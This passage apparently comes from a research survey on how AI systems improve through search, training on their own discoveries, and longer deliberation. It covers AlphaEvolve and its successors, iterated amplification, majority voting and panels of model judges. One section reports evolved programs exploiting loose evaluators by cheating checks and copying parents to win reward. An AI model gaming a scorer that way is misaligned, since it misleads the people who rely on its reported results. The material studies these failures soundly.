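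On this view, much depends on how far the rules carry over to new work, and there is some evidence that they do. Du and colleagues tested MLExpert on 12 tasks that involve redesigning one part of an algorithm, and its average score rose from 0.322 to 0.425. It did better than the untrained model on ten of the 12, though four tasks account for 87% of the total gain. On ten tasks from NatureBench, it matched published results on seven, compared with four before training. Frontis-MA1, using a different surrounding program, went from five to seven on the same ten tasks. These tests are small, and in all of them the model was given the problem and a scoring method that returns a result within hours.

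More machines could make up for slow feedback on experiments of moderate length. If each experiment takes one GPU a week, 1,000 GPUs would produce 8,000 results in eight weeks, as many as Zhang and colleagues used. But if the model is choosing among six-month projects, 1,000 teams would need four years to produce as many results, and by then some of the earliest would be out of date.

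## What does evolutionary program search gain from training on its own discoveries?

Evolutionary program search keeps a large collection of scored programs and has a language model write new ones based on those that scored better. The model usually stays fixed, but since 2025 three projects have also repeatedly trained it on the scores during the search. The trained models usually found slightly better programs than frozen copies that wrote the same number of programs. But a frozen model that kept written notes has since done at least as well, and only one small experiment has tested whether the training helps on a new problem.

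### The loop in FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind built FunSearch and its successor AlphaEvolve to find mathematical objects that a program can check, such as a graph with as many edges as possible and no triangles. A person writes an evaluator, a simple starting program and a description of the problem, which may include advice. The system then repeats five steps:

1. **Choose parents.** It picks one or more programs from the archive, which stores earlier programs with their scores. High-scoring programs have a better chance.
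2. **Build a prompt.** It combines the description with the parents and their scores.
3. **Write a variant.** The language model replies with changes to a parent's code.
4. **Evaluate.** The evaluator runs the variant, checks that the result is valid and computes a score.
5. **Store.** The variant joins the archive, and the system deletes weak programs when the archive is full.

Selection by score alone would soon fill the archive with near-copies of one program. FunSearch therefore divides the archive into islands, groups of programs that evolve separately. Some later systems also let the islands occasionally exchange their best programs. AlphaEvolve adds a grid that sorts programs by chosen features, such as complexity, and keeps the best one in each cell, so an unusual program only has to outscore similar ones.

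*Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) lists the differences between FunSearch and AlphaEvolve. FunSearch evolves one Python function of 10 to 20 lines. It uses millions of samples from a small model and didn't benefit from a larger one. AlphaEvolve evolves whole files of up to hundreds of lines, needs only thousands of samples and does better with a stronger model.

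AlphaEvolve can also evolve a program that searches for the object instead of one that constructs it directly. Each program gets a fixed amount of time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far. One slow call to the language model can therefore start a search through millions of candidates.

Like AIDE, both systems do amplification without distillation, because neither changes the model's weights. All the learning is stored in the archive. The model writes better variants late in a run because it is given better parents. On the next problem, the archive starts almost empty and the model retains nothing from the last one.

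### Packing 26 circles

One standard test is to pack 26 circles into a unit square, without overlaps, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. *ThetaEvolve* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) ran this test with a simplified version of AlphaEvolve that can work with or without training. The table gives the best score found by each point in the search without training, averaged over several runs. The figure for 512 programs comes from OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve.

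| Programs written | 1.5-billion-parameter model | 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.960 | 0.960 |
| 512 | 1.096 | |
| 33,280 | | 2.63542 |
| 51,200 | | 2.63595 |
| 102,400 | 2.027 | |
| 307,200 | 2.099 | |

The larger model passed the human record of 2.634 within 33,280 programs and AlphaEvolve's 2.63586 within 51,200. The smaller model levelled off far below both, and more search didn't close the gap, since tripling its output from 102,400 programs added only 0.07.

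Wang and colleagues also found that search with an archive of 70 programs improved faster over roughly the first 20,000 programs than search with an archive of 10,000, because it returned to the best programs more often. After that, search hardly improved with the smaller archive but kept improving with the larger one.

### AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems

Georgiev and colleagues ran AlphaEvolve on 67 problems in analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. It matched the best known result on most of them and improved on it in several. Preparing a problem usually took a few hours at most.

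Besides improving numerical results, AlphaEvolve found a general construction for the finite field Kakeya problem, which concerns sets that contain a line in every direction. A second AI system, Deep Think, proved the construction correct, and a third, AlphaProof, turned the proof into a form that a computer can check. A construction for a related problem led Tao to write a separate paper.

AlphaEvolve did best when the score was smooth, so that small improvements to a program raised the score slightly. It sometimes struggled on other problems and in several cases did not match the best known result. This is a serious limit for research, where a project may show no measurable progress until it works. Georgiev and colleagues also acknowledge that experts using conventional methods could probably have made some of the same improvements.

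They also compared an expensive language model with one that cost 15 to 30 times less per unit of text. On an easier problem, the cheap model needed about twice as many calls but was still much cheaper overall. On a harder one, it never found the most elaborate constructions. Runs that used only expensive models sometimes did worse than runs that mixed in a cheap one, possibly because the cheap model's output added variety.

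People still chose the 67 problems and decided how to score them. AlphaEvolve looked for program changes worth making, which is only part of what a researcher has to judge.

### Programs that exploit a loose evaluator

Evolution favours any program that scores well, even for the wrong reason. Georgiev and colleagues call the choice of evaluator critical to the quality of the results. Several systems have had to deal with gaps between the score and the real goal.

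- **Tolerances.** OpenEvolve's circle evaluator ignores overlaps of up to 0.000001. With 26 circles, this can add up to 0.000026 to the score, about 100 times the margin by which ThetaEvolve beat the previous record. Wang and colleagues shrank their circles slightly to remove the overlaps, and their result was still a record.
- **Mistakes in the evaluator.** AlphaEvolve's published evaluator for one problem contained typos, so it scored a slightly different problem. Wang and colleagues corrected it, and their scores are therefore not comparable with AlphaEvolve's.
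- **Cheating code.** Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026), in *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, added checks on the values and types that programs return after they saw programs cheat.
- **Copying.** If the reward is the new program's score, a model can earn a high reward by returning its parent unchanged. ThetaEvolve gives unchanged programs −0.3, which is worse than the −0.1 for a program whose answer breaks the rules.

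Mathematical constructions are an unusually good case because a careful evaluator can check them exactly, so r is close to 1 in the best-of-n model. A language-model judge of research proposals cannot check them exactly, and its gaps would be much harder to find.

### EvoTune: training on ranked pairs

*Algorithm Discovery With LLMs* (Surina, Mansouri and colleagues, 2025) adds training to a search like FunSearch. Its system, EvoTune, takes all the working programs that the model wrote for the same prompt and pairs those in the better half with those in the worse half. It also pairs failed programs with working ones. Direct preference optimisation then trains the model to make the better program in each pair more likely and the worse one less likely. Each round of training starts again from the original model and uses good programs from the whole run, partly to preserve variety.

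The EvoTune paper compares EvoTune with the same search using a frozen model, on three tasks and with three small models. Both versions wrote the same number of programs. The table gives the average gap between the best 50 programs and the best possible result once each search had written 22,400 programs, averaged over ten runs. Lower is better.

| Task | Llama, frozen | Llama, trained | Phi, frozen | Phi, trained | Granite, frozen | Granite, trained |
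|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packing items into bins | 4.35 | 3.73 | 3.60 | 3.12 | 3.33 | 3.18 |
| Travelling salesman | 2.565 | 2.554 | 2.583 | 2.551 | 2.534 | 2.504 |
| Fitting blocks on a grid | 0.148 | 0.126 | 0.125 | 0.115 | 0.111 | 0.105 |

Training helped in all nine comparisons, by between 0.4% and 15%. In eight of them, the trained model did at least as well after 16,000 programs as the frozen one did after 22,400, so training helped about as much as generating 40% more programs. This comparison doesn't count the computing power used for training, so EvoTune is more efficient only if training used less than writing and testing the extra 6,400 programs would have.

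The choice of model mattered more than the training did. Frozen Granite beat trained Llama on every task.

Surina and colleagues also tried fine-tuning the model on high-scoring programs, the closest match to distillation in expert iteration. This did worse than training on pairs and was more sensitive to its settings. Nearly every training run raised the average score, but improving the best programs took careful tuning.

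### ThetaEvolve: training on the score itself

ThetaEvolve's training signal is the score. At each step it picks 32 parents and has the model write 16 variants of each. Training then makes variants that scored above their group's average more likely and the others less likely. All 512 variants also go through the usual archive.

These are the 8-billion-parameter model's average scores over three runs. The frozen model was also tested with about 50% more programs.

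| Problem | Trained, 65 steps | Frozen, 65 steps | Frozen, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle packing (higher is better) | 2.635984 | 2.635420 | 2.635954 |
| Third autocorrelation inequality (lower) | 1.5210 | 1.5498 | 1.5491 |
| Largest determinant of a 29 × 29 matrix (higher) | 0.5696 | 0.5500 | 0.5515 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher) | 0.9444 | 0.9411 | 0.9418 |

(The autocorrelation problems ask for a function that makes a certain ratio as large or as small as possible.)

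The trained model did better on all four, and on the last three the frozen model barely improved with the extra 35 steps. The result on the matrix problem was less clear with the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The frozen model averaged 0.492 after 300 steps, slightly above the trained model's 0.481 after 100, although the best trained run still scored higher.

Two controls help explain the gain. In the first, Wang and colleagues trained the model without an archive, so every attempt started from the original program. The trained model did worse than the frozen model with an archive, so the archive seems to contribute more than the training. A good solution is almost impossible to write in one attempt, so the model can only learn from good attempts if it starts from programs that are already fairly good.

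The second control rewarded the model for any answer in the right format, regardless of its score. On the third autocorrelation problem, the small model averaged 1.678 with this reward, about the same as the frozen model's 1.677, and 1.641 when rewarded with the real score. Training on the real score therefore taught the model something about the problem beyond how to format its answers.

### TTT-Discover: training for one excellent answer

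Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, argue that the usual goal of reinforcement learning, maximizing average reward, is wrong for discovery because only the best attempt counts. Suppose one policy always scores 0.8, and another scores 1.0 one time in a hundred and otherwise 0. The first has a much higher average, but in 512 attempts the second has a 99.4% chance of scoring 1.0 at least once.

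Their system, TTT-Discover (for test-time training, or training while working on the problem), therefore replaces the average reward with

J = log E[e^(βR)]

where R is the reward for an attempt, E is the average over attempts and β controls how strongly the best ones count. As β grows, this objective approaches the best reward. Each attempt gets a weight w = e^(βR)/E[e^(βR)], and training pushes its probability up if w is above 1 and down if w is below 1. An additional penalty keeps the model close to the original. Here is an invented group of four attempts with β = 20:

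| Reward | Push from average-reward training (reward − average) | Push from TTT-Discover (w − 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.25 | −1.00 |
| 0.8 | +0.05 | −0.57 |
| 0.8 | +0.05 | −0.57 |
| 0.9 | +0.15 | +2.15 |

Ordinary training encourages the two fairly good attempts. TTT-Discover discourages them and puts all its weight on the best one.

It uses a formula similar to AlphaGo Zero's to choose which earlier solution to improve. One difference is that Q is the best result found from a solution instead of the average, for the same reason.

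Yuksekgonul and colleagues ran 50 steps of 512 attempts each with gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, for about $500 per problem. On an Erdős problem about how little two sets of numbers can overlap, they lowered the best known bound from 0.380924 to 0.380876. They also made one piece of graphics-card code run in 2,198 microseconds, compared with 4,531 for the best human version. In a past programming contest, their score of 567,062 beat the best human score of 566,997.

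The baselines used the same number of attempts from a frozen model, either as plain best-of-25,600 or inside OpenEvolve. The OpenEvolve baseline was at a disadvantage because its long prompts left many answers too little room to finish.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) later made a closer comparison in *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?*, running TTT-Discover's search with the training switched off. The frozen model reached 0.380945 on the Erdős problem, worse than the human record of 0.380927. The trained model did better on this problem and on the two others they tried. With a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, training helped on two of the three problems and made no difference on the third.

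### New bounds from a frozen model

Unlike these systems, the search in *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues, 2026) does not train the models that write its programs. "Reinforced" in the title refers to a reward that ranks programs in OpenEvolve's archive.

The problem is to fill a grid with as many 1s as possible so that no three rows and three columns meet in nine 1s. The reward is the number of 1s, doubled if it ties the record and quadrupled if it beats the record. If the record is 115, grids with 114, 115 and 116 of them score 114, 230 and 464. Each program also produces a second grid, which may break the rule and can add at most half a point. The second grid therefore affects the ranking only among programs whose first grids score the same.

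Bhan and colleagues found the exact answer for three grid sizes where it was unknown, and lower bounds for 41 more. On seven sizes with known answers, they matched four. Each size cost about $15 to $30. The experiment had no trained model for comparison, so it doesn't show what training would add, but it shows how far a frozen model can get on a small budget.

### Does the training carry over to new problems?

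TTT-Discover tunes a model's weights to one problem. Yuksekgonul and colleagues say that their policy needs to solve only that problem and that its average performance doesn't matter. Training for the next problem starts again from the original weights.

This is a real loop with many rounds, which the engineering projects in the previous section lacked. But it gets better at one problem and then loses what it learned before starting the next. AlphaGo Zero gained general skill at Go because it trained on millions of games and its network kept what it learned.

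EvoTune's test results don't measure transfer to new problems. Surina and colleagues tested the discovered programs on new sets of items, cities and blocks, where they still did better than programs from the frozen model. This shows that a bin-packing program, for example, works on other items, but it doesn't show that the model has become better at inventing programs.

Wang and colleagues ran the only real test of transfer among these projects. They froze the 1.5-billion-parameter model after 150 steps of training on circle packing and used it to search on other problems. Its average results were clearly better than the untrained model's and often as good as those of models trained on the new problems. Its best results were only slightly better than the untrained model's.

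This is encouraging, but the result comes from one small model, taken from the best training run. The problems were also similar, because each asked for numerical code that improves a construction. The model may have learned to write better optimisation code, or to make changes that don't crash, without becoming a better judge of ideas. The format control doesn't settle this, because it measured progress on the training problem. A stronger test would train a model on many different problems, then compare it with the original on new ones, with the same budget for both.

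It may also help to train only the part of the system that chooses what to try next. *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) describes a system that trains a small model to propose each change while a stronger frozen model writes the code. The small model is similar to the advice model that Zhang and colleagues trained on Kaggle problems, but it adapts to one problem at a time.

A discovery can also carry over to other problems without any training if the search produces the right kind of program. *ImprovEvolve* (Kravatskiy, Khrulkov and Oseledets, 2026) evolved separate functions for starting, improving and disturbing a solution. Its first problem was to fit 11 hexagons into the smallest possible larger hexagon. AlphaEvolve had reduced the larger hexagon's side length from the human record of 3.9434 to 3.9301, and ImprovEvolve reduced it to 3.9245. The same program then set records for 12, 15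 and 16 hexagons. A program that an ordinary evolutionary search had produced for 11 hexagons gave overlapping hexagons when tried on more.

### Hill Sampling: keeping only the best program

Beck and colleagues tested how much of this machinery is necessary. Their method, Hill Sampling, has no archive, islands or training. A frozen model writes up to 512 variants of the current best program. The best variant replaces the current program if it scores at least as well, and the process repeats.

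Hill Sampling beat ThetaEvolve's circle-packing record by less than 0.00000001, after 14 rounds that took less than five hours on eight GPUs. On the Erdős problem, it reached 0.380898, which is better than AlphaEvolve's 0.380923 but worse than TTT-Discover's 0.380876. With a different model that had about a sixth as many parameters as TTT-Discover's, it reached 0.380882. On a problem about sums and differences of sets, it scored 1.110, below AlphaEvolve's 1.158 and the best published result of 1.21.

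Beck and colleagues also compared Hill Sampling with training and concluded that training was an unnecessary complication. They trained with evolution strategies, which adds random noise to copies of the model's weights, scores each copy and moves the weights towards the noise that scored best. Training raised the average score on circle packing but lowered the best score. Adding the noise without learning from it gave a higher best score, and plain repeated sampling gave a higher one still.

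This supports the point by Yuksekgonul and colleagues that a better average doesn't guarantee a better maximum. But Beck and colleagues also tried versions of evolution strategies that rewarded the best attempts, and these still did worse than Hill Sampling on the Erdős problem. They didn't test the kind of reinforcement learning that ThetaEvolve and TTT-Discover use, and they used a different model for each problem and only three runs per method. Their results are good evidence that simple search is a strong baseline, but they don't show that it beats training in general.

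### Keeping the lessons in notes

Liu and colleagues replaced training with written memory in both TTT-Discover and ThetaEvolve, leaving the rest of each system unchanged. Every few steps, the frozen model writes guidelines and strategies. Guidelines cover practical lessons, such as what makes programs crash. Strategies describe the ideas behind changes that raised a score, when those ideas apply, and how earlier programs used them. For each parent program, the model picks strategies that might help and adapts them into instructions. It writes half of the new programs using these instructions and the other half using only the guidelines.

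| Problem | Frozen | Trained | Frozen with notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| *TTT-Discover, 120-billion-parameter model* | | | |
| Erdős overlap (lower is better) | 0.380945 | 0.380876 | 0.380862 |
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower) | 1.505966 | 1.50287 | 1.502745 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher) | 0.953682 | 0.9591 | 0.960784 |
| *ThetaEvolve, 8-billion-parameter model* | | | |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher) | 0.947375 | 0.9469 | 0.948148 |
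| Third autocorrelation inequality (lower) | 1.519277 | 1.4930 | 1.464224 |
| Largest determinant (higher) | 0.571085 | 0.5764 | 0.579938 |

The notes gave better results in every comparison, including three more with Qwen3-8B. They took 83% to 85% less computation than training and about half the time. In the fourth row, the frozen model did slightly better than the trained one, so part of the advantage ThetaEvolve reported there may have been luck.

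The scores for the trained models come from the original papers, because Liu and colleagues didn't rerun the training. Each figure is also a best score, and best scores vary from run to run. The margins are small, so it is safer to conclude that the notes matched training than that they beat it. Even so, if a few pages of text can replace the weight updates, those updates probably didn't give the model much judgment that it couldn't have written down.

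*LabBook* (Yuan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) replaces the population of programs used in evolutionary search with a single agent, which writes one program at a time and rewrites a notebook after each result. A complete log keeps every program and its score, and the agent can consult up to five items from it before writing the next program. Ordinary evolutionary search shows the model only the selected parents, so the model usually loses access to useful clues in failed attempts.

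Yuan and colleagues compared LabBook with three evolutionary systems at the same cost on 49 open-ended computer science problems, each scored from 0 to 100. With one language model, LabBook averaged about 44, while the best competing system averaged about 38. With another model, the averages were about 40 and 33. The comparison didn't include a system that trains its model.

A search can use a more structured memory to learn which ideas are worth trying. *Contrastive Concept-Tree Search for LLM-Assisted Algorithm Discovery* (Leleu, Gunathilaka and colleagues, 2026) uses a frozen model to label each program with the concepts it uses. The search compares how often each concept appears in good and bad programs, and more often picks parents with promising combinations. It improved faster than searches that chose parents by score, and most of the gain came from learning which concepts to avoid.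 This gives a small, readable estimate of which ideas are valuable, but the search has to learn it again for each problem.

*AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) lets the model run its own experiments. Each island has an agent that works in one continuing conversation. Before submitting a program for an official score, the agent can write and run up to ten test scripts, for example to see how the program handles a particular kind of input. The official test cases are hidden from the agent, as is anything its program prints during official scoring, because the program could print information about those cases.

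Peng and colleagues compared this system with an identical one in which the agent couldn't run experiments. On bin packing and factory scheduling, the version with experiments produced better programs on average with each of the three language models they tried, on both the hidden cases and new ones. It also needed far fewer official evaluations to match the other version's final quality. On 12 problems that required finding the equation behind a dataset, it found the correct one more often. These results measure the value of being able to experiment, but not how well the agent chose its experiments. Measuring that would require comparing its choices with different ones made under the same budget.

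## Can longer deliberation improve judgment when no answer can be checked?

The evolutionary systems needed a program that could score every attempt. Nobody has such a program for choosing which of three experiments a team should run this week. A model can still think longer, or ask itself several smaller questions, before it answers. This could work as an amplifier if the slower answers are right more often than the fast ones.

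### From tree search to thinking longer

In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (October 2017), AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that any amplifier can replace tree search in AlphaGo Zero's loop if it produces better judgments than the fast policy A does alone. One candidate splits a question into parts and has A answer each part. Another has A repeatedly revise a set of working notes.

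If Amplify(A) is the slow procedure applied to policy A, training stops changing the policy when A = Amplify(A), meaning its first answers already match what it would conclude after deliberating. In Go, this fixed point would be a network whose move probabilities the search no longer changes.

Christiano was interested in this because ordinary reinforcement learning needs a reward function, and nobody knows how to write a faithful one for most things people care about. The loop needs only a way to improve a policy. He hoped that a model that started out close to aligned, meaning that it tries to do what people want, could become both smarter and more aligned by thinking longer.

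This is also attractive for research judgment, which can only be scored against real results months later, if ever. But a fixed point only guarantees that the model's answers are consistent with each other. A model that overrates filters in its first answer and in every sub-answer could be at a fixed point and still be wrong.

### The 2018 experiments

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, tried the idea under the name Iterated Amplification. A human receives a question and chooses subquestions, copies of the model answer them, and the human combines the answers. The model then trains to predict the combined answer directly. To save the human's time, a second model learns to imitate how the human chooses subquestions and combines answers.

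They used five toy tasks. In one, the model sees a rule that sends each of 64 items to another item, and has to work out where an item ends up after as many as 63 applications of the rule. Ten applications are the same as five followed by five more, so every question splits into smaller ones:

1. The model's first answers are random. Questions about two or three applications need only single steps, which the procedure can look up, so the model learns these first.
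2. The procedure can now answer questions about four to seven applications by asking the model twice and, for odd numbers, looking up one more step. The model learns these answers too.
3. Each further stage roughly doubles the range, until the model can answer for 63 applications in one pass.

A model trained with Iterated Amplification learned all five tasks without being given correct final answers. It learned almost as quickly as a model that was given them, using about twice the computation per question. It needed only 6,000 to 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question, while the comparison model needed tens of millions of correct answers.

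This was good evidence that the loop can be stable when its target keeps moving and no external reward guides it, but it was not evidence about judgment. A hand-written algorithm, rather than a person, supplied the splits, and Christiano and colleagues say that the results provide no evidence about whether people can split up interesting real problems. The single-step lookups also always returned the truth, which tied the model's answers to facts even though nobody gave it the final answers. In research, the equivalent of a lookup is an experiment or a published result, and no known rule for combining them is as dependable as "five and then five more".

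Errors also build up with depth. If the model is right 95% of the time at one level and a question at the next level needs two of its answers, both will be right only about 90% of the time.

Christiano and colleagues argue that real questions can be split into smaller ones. Their example is a choice between two designs for a city's transit system, whose real outcome would take ten years to observe. Copies of the model could estimate costs, look for risks and assess how well each design serves different groups, and a person could weigh the results. This can be inefficient and still be useful, because a model can learn from ten copies that together do 10% better than one. The team with one GPU could similarly ask how much of its training text is poor, what similar filters have achieved and how much scores vary between runs. I expect that to help a little, but the 10% has to be a gain in true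 quality, which the team can't see while it is deliberating.

### "Someone actually wins the game"

A reader raised this difficulty in a comment on Christiano's post, arguing that tree search works as an amplifier because "eventually someone actually wins the game", which stops the network's beliefs from drifting away from reality. A model that consults itself has no such event to learn from.

The reader later withdrew part of the objection, having first thought Christiano meant searching through the model's predictions of its own behaviour, when he meant splitting up tasks. Christiano still agreed that AlphaGo Zero is in a real sense "better-grounded" than iterated amplification in general, and more likely to be stable. He said this was part of the motivation for running experiments.

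Another comment suggested that iterated amplification is grounded too, because at the bottom of the process a human answers without any help from the model. The reply agreed that this grounds the training data, but not the amplification itself. By contrast, a simulated game of Go has a winner even if both players move at random, so even a terrible player gets an accurate signal.

The objection seems right when applied to research, where an hour of deliberation produces no experimental result. Basing the process on human judgment helps only as far as human opinion about research is reliable, and Szegedy's complaint about his mentors is a reason to doubt that.

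AlexMennen (2018), in *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment*, distinguishes capability from alignment, either of which the loop could preserve or lose. (IDA stands for iterated distillation and amplification, another name for Christiano's scheme.) A Go program is capable if it can steer the game toward its goal, and aligned if that goal is to win. A tree search guided by an arbitrary value network would be capable but not aligned, because it would skilfully reach positions that have nothing to do with winning.

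In AlphaGo Zero, search improves both capability and alignment, because it also corrects positions the network has misjudged. Distillation loses a little of both through imperfect copying, but the loop works because search gains more than distillation loses. AlexMennen hopes for the same in Christiano's scheme, where extra computation would add capability and the human overseer would add alignment. On this view, distillation can do some damage as long as the next round of amplification repairs it.

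Longer deliberation about research could easily make a model more capable without improving its judgment. A model that has learned to prefer ideas that read well would get better at finding and defending such ideas.

### What thinking can add

Deliberation can bring in evidence that the model already has but didn't use in its first answer. For example, the model might take into account that the team's text has already been through a similar filter, which makes a 4-point gain much less likely.

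Longer deliberation can also catch inconsistencies. Suppose the model estimates that the filter has a 30% chance of adding 4 points and otherwise adds nothing, but elsewhere puts the expected gain at 2 points. These can't both be right, because 30% of 4 is 1.2. Thinking will reveal the conflict, though it may not reveal which number is wrong. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), a system that combined AI-written reviews found more contradictions in papers with each added review, up to the six tried, and the largest gain came from the second.

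Deliberation can't supply facts that are in neither the model nor the question. More thought can at most reach the best answer possible with the information the model has. For example, it couldn't identify which of the three text-cleaning methods described earlier works.

*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) reports that on factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote more than eight times as much reasoning at higher reasoning-effort settings, with almost no change in accuracy. GPT-5 gained 3% to 5% on one benchmark when its reasoning effort went from low to medium, and nothing more at high effort.

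### Five votes

Perhaps the simplest kind of deliberation is to ask for a judgment several times and take the majority. Suppose each of five judgments is right 60% of the time and their errors are independent. The majority is right when at least three are right:

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 68%

If all five judgments are wrong whenever one is, the majority is right 60% of the time, and the four extra judgments use computing time without improving accuracy.

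Repeated samples from one model usually fall between these cases. Suppose that on half of all questions the model leans the right way and answers correctly 80% of the time, while on the other half it leans the wrong way and answers correctly only 40% of the time. Its average is still 60%. Here is the accuracy of the majority, in per cent:

| Number of votes | 1 | 3 | 5 | 9 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
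| Independent errors | 60 | 64.8 | 68.3 | 73.3 | 84.6 |
| One shared error | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong lean on half the questions | 60 | 62.4 | 63.0 | 62.3 | 57.7 |

In the last row, more votes eventually lower accuracy because voting finds the model's most common answer, which is wrong on half the questions.

In the same model, suppose that training copies the five-vote majority perfectly and the process repeats without outside results. Average accuracy rises from 60% to 63% after the first round, then falls to 59%, 52% and finally 50%, as the trained model becomes certain of every answer it initially favored. A developer who checked only the first round would see an improvement. If the trained model had initially favored the right answer to every question, the same process would have brought its accuracy close to 100%. The process itself gives no way to distinguish the two cases.

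### Does more reasoning make better judgments?

Longer deliberation improves judgment most clearly in mathematics and code, where a model can check the answer as it thinks. In *Libra* (2025), models that reason before answering were right 73.7% to 78.7% of the time when judging answers to hard mathematics problems, compared with 55.1% to 69.1% for models that don't. These were different models, so the gap may not come from reasoning alone.

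*Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes a more controlled comparison by running the same small Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off. As judges, the models picked the better of two responses on three benchmarks where the right choice is known. Reasoning helped most in mathematics and coding, but on safety and knowledge questions it helped little or made the judge worse. In some of the failures, reasoning led the judge to consider irrelevant factors.

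Longer reasoning has less predictable effects on judgments about evidence. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) describes a test in which Gemini 2.5 Flash had to say how confident climate experts were in scientific statements. It was right 41.7% of the time with no reasoning and 45.0% with up to 192 tokens (pieces of words) of reasoning. Accuracy fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens and was back at 41.7% at the maximum of 24,576. On a second set of questions, about classifications by the cancer agency IARC, the model did worse with any amount of reasoning than with none.

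For estimates of unknown quantities, *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) found that the choice of model mattered more than how much it reasoned. GPT-5.2 improved from low to medium reasoning effort but showed no clear further gain at high effort.

Forecasts resemble research decisions more closely because their outcomes eventually become known. In *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026), GPT-5.4 forecast 90 questions from the prediction market Polymarket that resolved in May 2026. An agent that reasoned and searched freely did much worse when reasoning effort was low, while one that had to break each question into explicit factors stayed fairly stable and did better at every level of effort. This is some support for Christiano's idea of splitting questions, though both agents could search for new information, which pure deliberation can't do.

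Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) tested research judgment directly in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*. They paired published methods from the same benchmark's leaderboard, removed the results, and asked a model which method had scored higher. The model saw each pair in both orders and had to be right both times, so random guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

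| Model | Reasoning | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | low | 57.7% |
| GPT-5 | medium | 59.6% |
| GPT-5 | high | 61.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | off | 20.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | on | 25.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | none | 30.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | instructed to reason first | 27.4% |

GPT-5 gained 3.4 points from low to high effort, which is about two standard errors with 869 pairs. It gained a similar 3.1 points on a separate set from other fields, so the effect is probably real but small. Some of GPT-5's accuracy may also come from remembering the published results. The small models scored close to chance with or without reasoning.

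Review decisions are a noisier target. Konan, Liu and Liu (2026), in *PaperScorer*, asked models to predict whether a conference had accepted a machine learning paper, using equal numbers of accepted and rejected papers. A small model that was trained on past decisions and answers without reasoning was right 68% of the time on papers from the ICLR conference. That was 2.7 points better than the best frontier model, although the frontier models ran at high reasoning effort. Every model was close to chance on papers with middling ratings.

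Konan and colleagues estimate very roughly that no predictor could exceed about 80%, because two committees reading the same papers often disagree. Even a lot of reasoning didn't make up for the frontier models never having trained on the decisions. The models were run only at high reasoning effort, so the result doesn't show how much the reasoning helped.

### Asking again, or asking other models

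Asking one model the same question several times helps a little. In *IF-RewardBench* (2026), two models ranked responses by how well they followed instructions. Taking the majority of three judgments instead of using one raised the correlation with the correct ranking by 0.01 to 0.04 in all four comparisons.

Asking different models should help more if their errors differ. With n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, a panel carries about as much information as

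n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. As n grows, this approaches 1/ρ, so at ρ = 0.4 no panel is worth more than 2.5 independent judges.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much judges' errors overlap, using nine models from seven families. The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and the majority opinion of 100 people served as the correct answer. The average error correlation was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and a predicted 94% if the errors had been independent. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions. On two other datasets, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. The comparison slightly favors the single judge, because Kohli could identify the best one only after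 seeing the answers.

Newer models are more accurate but don't make more varied errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared panels on two sets of response pairs, one general and one about safety:

| Panel | Pairs | Average judge | Majority vote | Error correlation | Worth in independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | general | 66% | 70.5% | 0.20 | 2.8 |
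| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | general | 92% | 93.3% | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Five small open models | safety | 65% | 69.0% | 0.29 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | safety | 71% | 68.0% | 0.60 | 1.4 |

The three frontier models come from different companies, yet on the general pairs they all made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. On the safety pairs, their majority vote was less accurate than the average member. Adding the five small models to six frontier ones doubled the effective number of judges on the general pairs, from 1.9 to 3.8, but accuracy rose only from 90.0% to 91.5%.

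*OSReward* (2026) had models judge whether a computer-using agent had completed its task. A vote among the top three judges beat the best single judge by about a point, at several times the cost. Extra thinking helped the weakest judge by a few points but barely helped the best ones.

### Does debate help?

In a debate, judges see one another's reasons before they settle on an answer. Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, tested a short version on 202 questions from a tournament on the forecasting website Metaculus. Three models each made a forecast, read the other two forecasts and the reasoning behind them, and then revised their own. The group's answer was the median forecast. Forecasts were scored by log loss, which is lower when a forecast gives a higher probability to what happened. Always answering 50% gives a log loss of 0.69.

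| Group | Same information? | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
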